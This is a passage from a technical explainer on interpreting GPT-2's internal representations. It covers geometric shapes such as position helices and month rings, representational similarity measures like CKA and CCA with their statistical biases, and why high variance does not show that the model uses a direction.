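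The position embeddings of GPT-2 small form a helix, and averaging them in groups of 10 did little harm because the model gets fine position information elsewhere. When the model processes one token repeated 1,024 times, the states before the third block also form a helix, which lies in nearly the same three dimensions but follows a different path. Averaging this second helix in groups of 10 badly disrupted a head in the third block that normally attends to the previous token, so its fine detail does affect a computation. The two helices look alike in a plot, and the difference appeared only when they were changed.

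### Separating position from context

To look for a position curve in ordinary text, researchers have split GPT-2's hidden states at each layer into averages. For text $c$ and position $t$,

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + r_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the states, $\text{pos}_t$ is the average at position $t$ over all texts minus $\mu$, and $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average over text $c$ minus $\mu$. The remainder, $r_{c,t}$, is what is specific to that token in that place. This is a two-way analysis of variance applied to vectors. The curve that Ning and colleagues found comes from averages like $\text{pos}_t$.

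If all the texts have the same length, the variances of the three parts add up to the total. A plot of $\text{pos}_t$ should come with position's share of that total, because the curve looks equally clean whether the share is 40% or 1%. The share can be large at the start of the network. According to Adler and colleagues' figures, position accounts for 60% of the raw variance in the starting vectors of common tokens.

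Averaging over too few texts can create a position curve where none exists. With 100 texts, the average at each position still contains noise with a hundredth of the variance of the remainders. Neighbouring positions in a text have similar remainders because they share their context, so this noise is smooth, and PCA turns smooth noise into waves. Computing $\text{pos}_t$ separately on two halves of the texts shows whether a curve is real, because only a real one lies in the same directions in both halves.

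### The circle of weekdays

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not all language model features are one-dimensionally linear*, reported that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B place the days of the week and the months of the year on circles. They used sparse autoencoders, grouped related learned directions, and rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time. They then ran PCA on these reconstructions rather than on the raw hidden states. Rebuilding from one group removes everything outside it, so a circle can appear in the reconstruction even if it is invisible in a plot of the full states.

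Any seven points around a centre fall in one of 360 orders if direction and starting point don't matter, so randomly labelled weekdays would appear in calendar order in one plot out of 360. Seven centred points have at most six principal components, which make 15 pairs, so a researcher who looks at every pair has up to a 4% chance of finding a correctly ordered ring among unrelated vectors. Someone who also looks through hundreds of groups of directions should expect to find a few such rings. Twelve months have about 20 million possible orders, so a complete ring of months in the right order can't reasonably be luck.

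Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles by intervening on them in tasks that require counting forward from a weekday or month. They ran these interventions only on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which are more than 50 times larger than GPT-2 small. The evidence for GPT-2 small itself is therefore geometric, not causal.

Even in larger models, the ring may not be the whole mechanism. The title of a 2026 paper by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, *Arithmetic in the wild: Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts*, describes a method other than simply stepping round a circle of 12 months.

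### What word counts predict

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, argue that these rings come from how often words occur near each other. They start with word embedding models such as Word2Vec, which have no layers that could do arithmetic. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together within a short window of text, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their separate probabilities. The relevant quantity is

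$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

An entry of $M$ is positive when its two words occur together more often than chance. Karkada showed earlier that training such a model approximately amounts to finding the leading eigenvectors of $M$.

The main assumption is translation symmetry, which means that $M_{ij}$ depends only on the distance between the two words on some scale, such as the number of months between January and April. The months then have the same kind of table as in the worked example, and the same proof gives waves. In English Wikipedia, the values for months fit this assumption well and fall off roughly exponentially with distance. For an exponential with range $\sigma$, on a scale where the year runs from −1 to 1, the wave with $n$ cycles a year has amplitude

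$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

in the limit of many evenly spaced words. The slowest waves have the largest amplitudes, which is why a plot of the first two components shows a plain ring. If the range is long, the first pair of components holds 61% of the variance and the second pair 15%, the same shares as the first and second components of a random walk.

Years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them, with frequencies that aren't whole numbers. Karkada and colleagues tested the predictions on embeddings of the 25,000 most frequent words in 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The months formed a ring, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed the predicted open curve, with kinks at the two world wars. The war years break the symmetry because so many articles discuss them. The kinks are arguably the most informative part of the plot, because any smooth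 sequence of years would have produced the rest.

The theory correctly predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute size. One reason is that the simple version assumes $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, but in practice about half are negative.

Karkada and colleagues then found similar shapes in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a model with two billion parameters, but they didn't test GPT-2. The Gemma results also show how easily other properties of the text can affect such a plot. Gemma splits years into separate digits, so years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar hidden states. For the names of US states, the first principal component mostly separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of their figure.

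"May" is also a verb, and it distorted the ring of months in the word embeddings, so Karkada and colleagues excluded it when they computed the components. Gemma had the same distortion in every layer when it received only the name of the month. When the prompt began with "The month of the year is", the distortion faded through the layers. Fixed word vectors can't use context, so word counts explain the ring better than they explain how context changes it in Gemma.

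### Removing the months' shared counts

If the ring came only from how often months occur with one another, removing those counts should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting $P_{ij}=P_iP_j$ for every pair of months, which makes their entries in $M$ zero and leaves all the other counts unchanged. The abstract describes the test as removing all the sentences in which two months occur together, but that would also have removed some occurrences of months with words such as "snow".

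The ring survived in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, with the months in the correct order. Karkada and colleagues explain this by the many other words that vary with the season. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the order of the months can still be recovered from the rest of the vocabulary. The twelve months and ten seasonal words were enough to restore the ring. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" didn't restore the order. They are a good control because they are common words with no season.

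They also prove that this robustness is expected when many words depend on the same hidden variable. The eigenvalues for the season grow with the number of seasonal words, while the number of entries for pairs of months stays at 144, so changing those entries hardly affects the leading eigenvectors. In the simplest version of the theory, an embedding with as many dimensions as words would reproduce the zeros in those entries, and the ring would disappear. An embedding with fewer dimensions keeps the seasonal structure but not the zeros, so the ring remains.

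The experiment tests word embeddings, not a language model. Nobody retrained Gemma or GPT-2 on altered text, so we can only infer that their rings would persist in the same way.

### What a circle is evidence of

A ring of months can be reproducible and far beyond chance even if the model doesn't use it to calculate anything. Word embeddings have the same ring, and they don't perform calculations such as counting forward from a month. If GPT-2 small has one too, the simplest explanation is that it learned which words occur together, as any model of text must.

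Decoding the year from a hidden state with a linear probe is largely the same finding as seeing a curve of years in a plot. Karkada and colleagues prove that such a probe can recover an item's position on the scale from a moderate number of these waves, and they recovered years between 1900 and 2020 from word embeddings.

A model could still learn a circle from word counts and then use it for arithmetic, and the interventions on Mistral and Llama suggest that some larger models do.

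Several inexpensive controls narrow down the possible explanations before anyone intervenes on the model.

| Control | Result if there is nothing beyond the simpler explanation |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | Correct order about as often as chance allows: 1 in 360 for weekdays, 1 in 20 million for months |
| Use unordered items, such as names of tools | A similar share of variance in the first two components |
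| Run an untrained network with the same design | The same curve |
| Build embeddings from word counts alone | The same ring, in the same order |
| Add each token's updates in random order | The same arch across layers |

Shuffling the labels doesn't move the points, so it tests the order of the items around the ring, not whether the ring is round. The researcher should also repeat the search for a good pair of components after each shuffle, because searching many pairs makes it more likely that one will show a good ordering by chance.

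Unordered items give a baseline for the share of variance that the first two components explain. Twelve unrelated vectors of equal length have 11 components of nearly equal size after centring, so the first two explain about 18%, compared with 59.5% in the invented example. For seven items the baseline is about 33%, so 40% in a weekday plot is unimpressive. The unordered items should match the months or weekdays in frequency and token count, since either property can dominate a component.

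An untrained GPT-2 has random embeddings, so it should show neither a ring of months nor a helix of positions. An arch across its layers would be unsurprising, because its blocks add vectors to a running sum, as a trained model's do. Comparing the two models separates what the trained one learned from what its design produces. The comparison can't show whether a shape reflects arithmetic or word counts, because the model learns both in training.

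To find what GPT-2's layers contribute to a ring in its hidden states, the researcher needs to compare it with the ring in embeddings built from word counts. OpenWebText is a better source for those counts than Wikipedia because it is modeled on GPT-2's training data. The two rings may differ, for example because "May" moves into place in the hidden states when the context makes it a month. That difference is what the layers contributed, and it is the best place to start an intervention.

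## Comparing whole layers, training runs and models

Coordinate 138 in one GPT-2 model has no particular relation to coordinate 138 in another trained from different random weights. Reordering the 768 coordinates of the residual stream, along with the matching weights and LayerNorm gains, would leave every prediction unchanged, and training does not favor any one order. The cosine between a token's states in the two models is therefore uninformative, even if the models work identically. Researchers instead run both models on the same text and compare how the tokens' states are arranged relative to one another within each model.

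### Four measures and what they ignore

Let $X$ and $Y$ be matrices with $n$ rows, where row $i$ of each holds the hidden state for token $i$. They can come from two training runs, two layers or two models of different width. In all the formulas below, the columns are centred.

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It computes the dissimilarity of every pair of tokens in each model, then correlates the two lists, usually by rank:

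$$D^X_{ij} = 1-\cos(x_i,x_j), \qquad \text{RSA} = \text{corr}_{i<j}\left(D^X_{ij},\,D^Y_{ij}\right)$$

Some researchers use the Pearson correlation between states instead of the cosine, which makes the result depend on the choice of axes.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a direction in $X$ and a direction in $Y$ along which the tokens' scores correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs in the same way, with scores uncorrelated with those of all earlier pairs. The usual summary is the average of these correlations or of their squares.

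*Procrustes alignment* rotates one set of states to lie as close as possible to the other. The remaining squared distance is

$$\min_R \lVert Y - XR\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_*$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of its singular values. Researchers usually scale both matrices to $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F = 1$ first.

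*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) became popular after Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, used it to compare networks. Its linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

The numerator equals the dot product of the two $n \times n$ tables $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$, which hold the dot products between tokens' hidden states. Linear CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between these two tables. For 131,072 states, each table would have 17 billion entries, but the formula above needs only $768 \times 768$ matrices.

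### One calculation

Take the four centred vectors from the PCA example, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 2), c = (−2, −1) and d = (−1, −2), as the states of the first model. Suppose a second model represents the same tokens as (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Then

$$Y^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix},\quad X^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}10&8\\8&10\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^{\top}Y=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

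The squared entries add up to 40, 328 and 8, so the CKA is $40/\sqrt{328\times 8} = 0.78$.

For Procrustes, the singular values of $Y^{\top}X$ are 6 and 2. After scaling, their sum is $8/\sqrt{80} = 0.89$, and the squared distance is $2 - 2\times 0.89 = 0.21$. For RSA, the pairs ac and bd have a cosine of −1 in both models. The other four pairs have cosines of 0.8 or −0.8 in the first model and 0 in the second, so the rank correlation is 0.87. CCA gives 1 because a single matrix maps the first model's states exactly onto the second's.

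| Measure | Changes that don't affect the score | Similarity in the example |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with cosines and ranks | Rotation; changing the length of any centred state | 0.87 |
| CCA | Any invertible linear change, including unequal stretching | 1 |
| Procrustes, after scaling | Rotation; uniform rescaling | 0.89 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation; uniform rescaling | 0.78 |

Whether 1 or 0.78 is the better score depends on whether stretching matters. One reason to ignore stretching is that the next layer can undo any invertible stretch. Kornblith and colleagues argue against ignoring it, because gradient descent learns along high-variance directions first and networks trained from different seeds develop similar leading principal components. CCA, which ignores stretching, would give two networks the same score whether they agreed only in their largest components or only in their smallest.

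They also prove that any measure that is unchanged by invertible linear transformations, as CCA is, gives the same score for all full-rank states with at least as many dimensions as samples. With 500 tokens, CCA would find a perfect match between almost any two layers of GPT-2 small. Even with 1,000 tokens, the average squared canonical correlation between two matrices of pure noise is about 0.77.

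A rotation-invariant measure seems the better choice for the residual stream, because GPT-2's LayerNorm makes it impossible to stretch the whole stream without changing the model's output. CCA suits final states better, because separately trained models can make identical predictions from stretched versions of the same vectors.

### High scores for unrelated data

CKA has a sample-size problem too. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are independent Gaussian noise with $p$ columns each. Every entry of $Y^{\top}X$ is a sum of $n$ products with mean 0 and variance 1, so its expected square is $n$, and the $p^2$ entries contribute $p^2n$ in total. The same calculation for $X^{\top}X$ gives $pn(p+n+1)$, because its diagonal entries are sums of squares and don't average out. Dividing one by the other,

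$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{p}{p+n+1}$$

| Tokens, at width 768 | CKA of unrelated noise |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 |
| 131,072 | 0.006 |

When the widths $p_1$ and $p_2$ differ, the approximation becomes $\sqrt{p_1/(p_1+n+1)}\,\sqrt{p_2/(p_2+n+1)}$. At 1,000 tokens, noise as wide as GPT-2 XL's states would score 0.52 against noise as wide as GPT-2 small's, while two sets of noise at the smaller width would score 0.43. A researcher could mistake the higher score for evidence that the larger model is more similar.

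Real hidden states have very unequal variances. For Gaussian data with unequal variances, the same calculation has the participation ratio in place of $p$, and this ratio can be far below 768. A participation ratio of 20 would lower the expected score for 100 unrelated tokens from 0.88 to 0.17. On the other hand, tokens from the same passage aren't independent, so the effective $n$ is smaller than the number of rows.

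The bias comes from the diagonals of $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$. Each token has a positive dot product with itself in both models, so the tables agree there even if they agree nowhere else. The correction sets both diagonals to zero and then centres each table $A$ with a slightly different formula:

$$\tilde A_{ij}=A_{ij}-\frac{\sum_{\ell}A_{i\ell}}{n-2}-\frac{\sum_{k}A_{kj}}{n-2}+\frac{\sum_{k,\ell}A_{k\ell}}{(n-1)(n-2)}\quad (i\neq j),\qquad \tilde A_{ii}=0$$

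Debiased CKA is the cosine similarity between the two corrected tables:

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde A_{ij}\tilde B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde B_{ij}^2}}$$

Before the correction, $A = XX^{\top}$ and $B = YY^{\top}$. When suitably scaled, the numerator and each sum under the square roots are unbiased estimators, but their ratio is not exactly unbiased. The score can be negative. In the four-token example, it is 0.59 instead of 0.78.

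Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a 1,024-by-1,024 random matrix with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. The ordinary CKA score rose with the number of columns, while the debiased score correctly showed no similarity. They then compared two image networks with brain scans of people viewing the same 720 images. Shuffling the scans, so that each image was paired with the response to another, hardly lowered the ordinary score, but the debiased score fell to zero.

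Anyone comparing language models can run the same control by shuffling the rows of one matrix. A stricter version for GPT-2 would shuffle only among tokens at the same position in different passages, so that any remaining similarity comes from position alone.

Even with the correction, CKA needs a large sample. For vision models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images per dataset, while a version that gives more weight to nearby pairs needed 30,000. If the data don't fit in memory, researchers can use the minibatch estimator from *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), which also sets the diagonals to zero.

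### Outliers and leading components

Both the numerator and the denominator of CKA contain squared dot products, so doubling the length of one state multiplies its dot product with itself by 4 and the square of that by 16. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), moving one data point in one of two identical sets of states can reduce their CKA to almost zero without affecting how well the classes separate. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, likewise found that they could often change CKA easily without substantially changing what a model does.

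GPT-2 has a natural outlier at position 0. For example, a 1,024-token text might have a first state of length 3,000 and other states of length 100, with the others having a participation ratio of 50 and no shared offset. If two layers both have this long first state but are otherwise unrelated, their CKA is about 0.98. If they are identical except that the first state has length 3,000 in one and 100 in the other, their CKA is about 0.17.

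A CKA heat map of GPT-2's layers could therefore show a sharp boundary at the third block, where the massive activation appears, followed by a square of nearly identical middle layers. The first token alone would be enough to cause both. For a single passage, setting the diagonals of the Gram matrices to zero removes most of this effect if the first token's hidden state is nearly orthogonal to the others. This doesn't help with several passages, because their first tokens have huge off-diagonal dot products with one another. Dropping position 0 from each passage avoids the problem.

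Large principal components have a similar effect. If $\lambda_i$ are the variances along $X$'s components and $u_i$ their normalised scores over the tokens, and $\mu_j$ and $w_j$ are the same for $Y$, then

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot w_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

Suppose one component holds 60% of the variance and 40 others hold 1% each. Deleting the 40 smaller components removes 40% of the variance, but the CKA between the original and reduced states is still 0.994, while the Procrustes similarity falls to $\sqrt{0.6} = 0.77$. Like CKA, RSA favours high-variance features.

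In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT base, which has 12 layers of 768 dimensions, like GPT-2 small. They started with the smallest components and continued until the reduced states differed from the originals more than the states of two models trained with different seeds differ from each other. They also trained a probe to classify the sentiment of sentences from the reduced states, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

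| Measure | Components deleted before the change exceeded the seed difference | Probe accuracy at that point, from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the canonical directions that account for more of the activations. It reacted earliest to deletions but did badly on another test. By this measure, layer 7 of one BERT was further from layer 7 of a BERT with a different seed than from any other layer of its own network. CKA placed the two layer 7s closer together than layers 4 and 7 of the same network. Procrustes was in between and could only distinguish layers that were four or five apart.

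### Does the score follow what the model does?

Ding and colleagues wanted to go beyond intuition about which networks should be similar. They chose a measurable behaviour, such as probe accuracy, and took the best-performing representation as a reference. They ranked the other representations twice, once by distance from the reference and once by difference in behaviour, then correlated the two rankings. These are the rank correlations for the BERT models.

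| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe for question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on sentences designed to defeat word-overlap shortcuts | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
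| Both seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes is never far behind the best measure, so it is a sensible default. All three measures call for caution, because in the last two rows they tracked accuracy on unusual inputs moderately well when only the fine-tuning seed varied, but weakly or not at all when the pretraining seed varied too. The high correlations in the first rows are also easier to achieve, since layer depth and probe accuracy both vary a lot there.

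Later work hasn't shown any one measure to be clearly best. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes some comparisons in which CKA followed behaviour better than CCA, and others in which newer measures did better than CKA. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) re-initialised or re-randomised individual layers of trained networks. CKA distinguished the two treatments, but it predicted test accuracy less well than simpler measures of how much the activations or output probabilities had changed.

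Researchers can also disagree about whether two models are similar because they use different measures. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that all pairwise distances can have the same order in two models, which gives them the same nearest neighbours, yet the models can fail a test based on CKA. This happens if the distances in one model are a strongly curved function of those in the other. Reporting a neighbour-based score alongside CKA would reveal this.

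### Across training seeds and layers

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple check for any similarity measure. If two networks differ only in their random seed, each layer of one should be most similar to the same layer of the other. On ten image networks with ten layers each, linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the CCA variants between 1.4% and 15.1%. But on the 12 sublayers of transformer encoders, every measure did reasonably well, and one CCA variant was slightly better than linear CKA. CKA's large advantage in image networks is therefore weak evidence that it is the best measure for GPT-2.

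The main study of training seeds in GPT-2 compared neurons rather than whole layers. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) correlated the activations of MLP neurons across models trained from five seeds, using 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5% of the neurons were universal, meaning that neurons in the other models consistently activated on the same inputs. In GPT-2 small, which has 36,864 MLP neurons, that would be about 370 to 1,840. Most of the universal neurons had a clear interpretation.

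Matching single units makes more sense for MLP neurons than for residual-stream coordinates, because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Rotating the neurons, unlike renumbering them, would therefore change the output. But two MLPs could divide the same information differently among their neurons, in which case few neurons would match but CKA would be high. So the study's low percentage of matching neurons doesn't mean that over 95% of what the models compute is different.

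The residual stream complicates comparisons between layers of one network. In image networks with residual connections, Kornblith and colleagues found that the similarities between layers formed a grid pattern. States recorded after the residual addition were similar to one another across layers, while activations from inside the blocks were not.

As with the cosines between neighbouring layers, much of the similarity could arise simply because each block adds to the states it receives. Suppose each block of GPT-2 XL lengthens the states by 4.5% by adding vectors whose similarity table is unrelated to all the previous ones but has the same participation ratio. The CKA would then be 0.996 between neighbouring layers and 0.91 between layers ten blocks apart, while the cosine between a token's states ten blocks apart would be only 0.64. A high CKA between residual-stream layers is therefore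 weak evidence that the blocks between them do little, and comparing what the blocks add is more informative.

A second measurement can confirm a pattern seen in a heat map. Kornblith and colleagues made an image network eight times deeper and found that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one. They also trained a classifier on each layer, and the classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers contributed little.

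### The same function from different states

Linear networks show most clearly how similarity of states can come apart from similarity of function. A two-layer linear network computes $y = W_2W_1x$, with hidden state $h = W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $G$,

$$W_2W_1 = (W_2G^{-1})(GW_1)$$

The network on the right gives the same output as the one on the left for every input, but its hidden states are $Gh$. The two sets of states in the worked example could belong to such a pair of networks, and a more extreme $G$ would lower their CKA further. Conversely, two networks with the same $W_1$ and different $W_2$ have identical hidden states but compute different functions.

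Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not All Solutions Are Created Equal*, worked out this dissociation for two-layer linear networks and supported it with simulations of nonlinear ones. Requiring robustness to weight noise tied the hidden states to the task, but requiring low generalisation error or robustness to input noise didn't.

Noise in the weights has this effect because random errors in $W_2$ cause output errors proportional to the squared length of the hidden states, while random errors in $W_1$ cause output errors proportional to the squared size of $W_2$. Stretching the hidden states increases the first error, and shrinking them increases the second because $W_2$ has to grow. Minimising the total error determines the hidden states except for a rotation, as separate weight penalties do in the recommender models that Steck and colleagues studied. Ordinary training includes weight decay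 and noisy updates, so networks trained in the same way may be more alike than their shared function requires, and their similarity may partly reflect how they were trained.

### Similar predictions don't guarantee similar states

Exact results are possible for GPT-2, even though it is not linear, because its output layer is a softmax over dot products. If two models with such an output layer and the same width assign exactly the same probabilities to every token after every input, their final states are the same up to an invertible linear transformation, provided that the differences between final states span the whole space and so do the differences between unembeddings. This *diversity condition* requires more tokens than dimensions, as is the case in GPT-2.

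Two training runs never give exactly the same probabilities, and nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee that the final states are close to a linear match. In their 2025 paper on closeness in distribution, Nielsen and colleagues prove that when there are more possible outputs than dimensions, some pairs of models have an arbitrarily small average Kullback–Leibler divergence but final states that are far from any linear match.

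The proof constructs such a pair of models. In the first, all the unembeddings have the same length $\rho$, and each final state points closest to the unembedding of the token the model predicts. The second is made by swapping the unembeddings among the tokens and moving each final state along with its predicted token. The two models still predict the same token for every input, but tokens that were neighbours in the first may be far apart in the second. As $\rho$ increases, the predicted token's probability approaches 1 in both models and the divergence approaches 0, while the final states stay the same. In a simulation, raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 lowered the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, and the average canonical correlation remained at about 0.001.

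As a corollary, if every distinct input in a dataset has a single correct output, two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have final states that aren't linearly related. Ordinary text fits this condition poorly, because many different words can follow the same context, and GPT-2 never comes close to a perfect loss on it. The corollary is therefore not evidence that two GPT-2 models trained from different seeds will differ in this way.

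The experiments on real images are suggestive but limited. Two networks with two-dimensional final states were trained to classify photographs into ten classes. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. Their average canonical correlation was 0.55. Their test losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the divergence between their output distributions was about 1.1, so the distributions were not similar despite the similar losses. Two dimensions also force the ten classes into a ring, where only their order can vary, while the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small leave far more room to represent every useful relation at once. In a separate test on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar distributions and more similar states.

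### A distance on logits that does bound similarity

The Kullback–Leibler divergence hardly registers changes to tokens with tiny probabilities, even when those changes require large movements of the states. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, therefore compare the logits directly. Let $u(x)$ be the list of a model's logits for input $x$, after subtracting their mean. The distance between two models is

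$$d_{\text{logit}}^2=\mathbb{E}_x\lVert u(x)-u'(x)\rVert^2$$

For two models whose final states both have $m$ dimensions, they prove that the average canonical correlation satisfies

$$m_{\text{CCA}}\;\ge\;1-\frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m}$$

where $\mu_m$ is the $m$-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of one model's logits. It has to be greater than 0, which means that the logits must vary in all $m$ directions. The same bound holds for the unembeddings. The models can have different architectures and numbers of layers, but need the same list of possible outputs.

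The usefulness of this bound for GPT-2 depends on $\mu_{768}$. If the logits varied equally in 768 directions, a squared distance of 10% of their total variance would guarantee an average correlation of at least 0.9. But GPT-2's final states vary very unevenly, so $\mu_{768}$ is probably tiny, and the distance would have to be much smaller for the bound to guarantee anything.

A second theorem bounds a different measure, $d_{\text{rep}}$, which is 0 only if one linear relation connects both the final states and the unembeddings of the two models:

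$$d_{\text{rep}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2m}{k-1}}\;\frac{d_{\text{logit}}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of tokens. The theorem requires that, for any choice of one reference token and $m$ others, the differences between their unembeddings are linearly independent, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value over all these choices. This condition is hard to satisfy with 50,257 tokens. A single pair of tokens with nearly identical unembeddings brings $\sigma_{\min}$ close to 0 and makes the bound useless.

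The divergence does control the logit distance if every token's probability is always at least some $\tau$ below 1/3 in both models:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}}$$

For GPT-2's vocabulary, $\tau$ is at most 1/50,257, and at that value the factor is about 24 million. Real models assign some tokens far smaller probabilities, so in practice a small divergence guarantees nothing about the states.

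The difference matters most for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. In the 2026 experiments, some students minimised the divergence from the teacher and others minimised a distance between logits. On artificial data, both kinds classified 99.9% of examples correctly, but the average canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 for students trained on divergence and 0.999 for those trained on logit distance. On a 100-class image dataset, the correlations were 0.52 and about 0.77, respectively. On bird pictures, a linear probe could hardly recover attributes such as crest colour from the students trained on divergence, although the teacher's states encoded them.

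Part of this gap may come from optimisation. On the artificial data and the bird pictures, the students trained on logits also ended up with a smaller divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise that divergence. The experiments don't show how much of the gap comes from optimisation and how much from the weakness of the measure.

Two GPT-2 models trained from different seeds share a vocabulary, so one can compute the logit distance between them directly. The theorems would apply only to their final states and unembeddings. Extending the theorems to earlier layers would require knowing which changes to intermediate states leave a model's predictions unchanged, which is still an open problem.

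## Testing whether the model uses what was found

PCA ranks directions by variance, but variance is a poor guide to how much a model's output depends on a direction. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the three coordinates that dominate cosine similarity in GPT-2's last layer and found a negligible effect on the model's predictions. A network can also rely on a direction with too little variance to show up in a two-dimensional plot. To find out which directions matter, a researcher has to change the hidden states during a run and measure the effect on the output.

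### Equal importance, unequal variance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute several known features of their input. One network, a four-layer MLP, received 32 binary inputs and had to report the value of one of them, which is easy, and whether the sum of four others was odd, which is hard. After training, it did both perfectly on new examples. Both answers are simple linear readouts from the last hidden layer, so the two features play the same role there. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

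If two equally common classes have mean states that differ by $\delta$, the difference contributes $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/4$ to the total variance. A feature with ten times the variance therefore has classes that are $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as far apart. The output layer can compensate by using weights 3.2 times as large for the hard feature, but PCA on the hidden states doesn't use those weights.

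The first two principal components showed two clean clusters, sorted entirely by the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but its accuracy on the hard feature fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four components. Training on more easy features moved the hard one into even later components. t-SNE did somewhat better when there was one easy feature, but it also failed when there were several.

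An intervention confirmed that the network used both directions. For each feature, adding multiples of the difference between the average hidden states with the feature present and absent flipped every label for that feature. The other feature's labels didn't change, except when the change along the hard feature's direction was extremely large. The hard feature's labels flipped after smaller changes, as expected given the shorter distance between its classes.

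The same imbalance also distorts RSA. Two networks that computed whether sums were odd or even looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple linear features. Cosine distance gave much the same result as Euclidean distance.

Part of the imbalance comes from the order in which the network learns the features, since training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Another part comes from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. For example, a network can compute "exactly one of A and B" as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". These methods use different intermediate results, so the variance spreads over more directions.

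Rare features also had less variance than common ones, though some of that follows from the definition of variance. A feature present in 10% of examples contributes $0.1 \times 0.9 \times \lVert\delta\rVert^2$, which is 36% of what it would contribute if present in half of them.

The bias doesn't always favour simple features. In transformers trained on strings of brackets, the simplest feature had the most variance just before the output, but maximum nesting depth had the most at the end of the encoder, the part that reads the input. We therefore can't correct a PCA of GPT-2 by assuming that it overstates simple features.

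### How far representation and computation can come apart

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data, as an extreme example. A program adds and multiplies encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and anyone with the key can decrypt the result of each step to get the value that the ordinary calculation would have given. Without the key, PCA or a linear probe would find nothing useful in the encrypted numbers, even though the program computes with them correctly.

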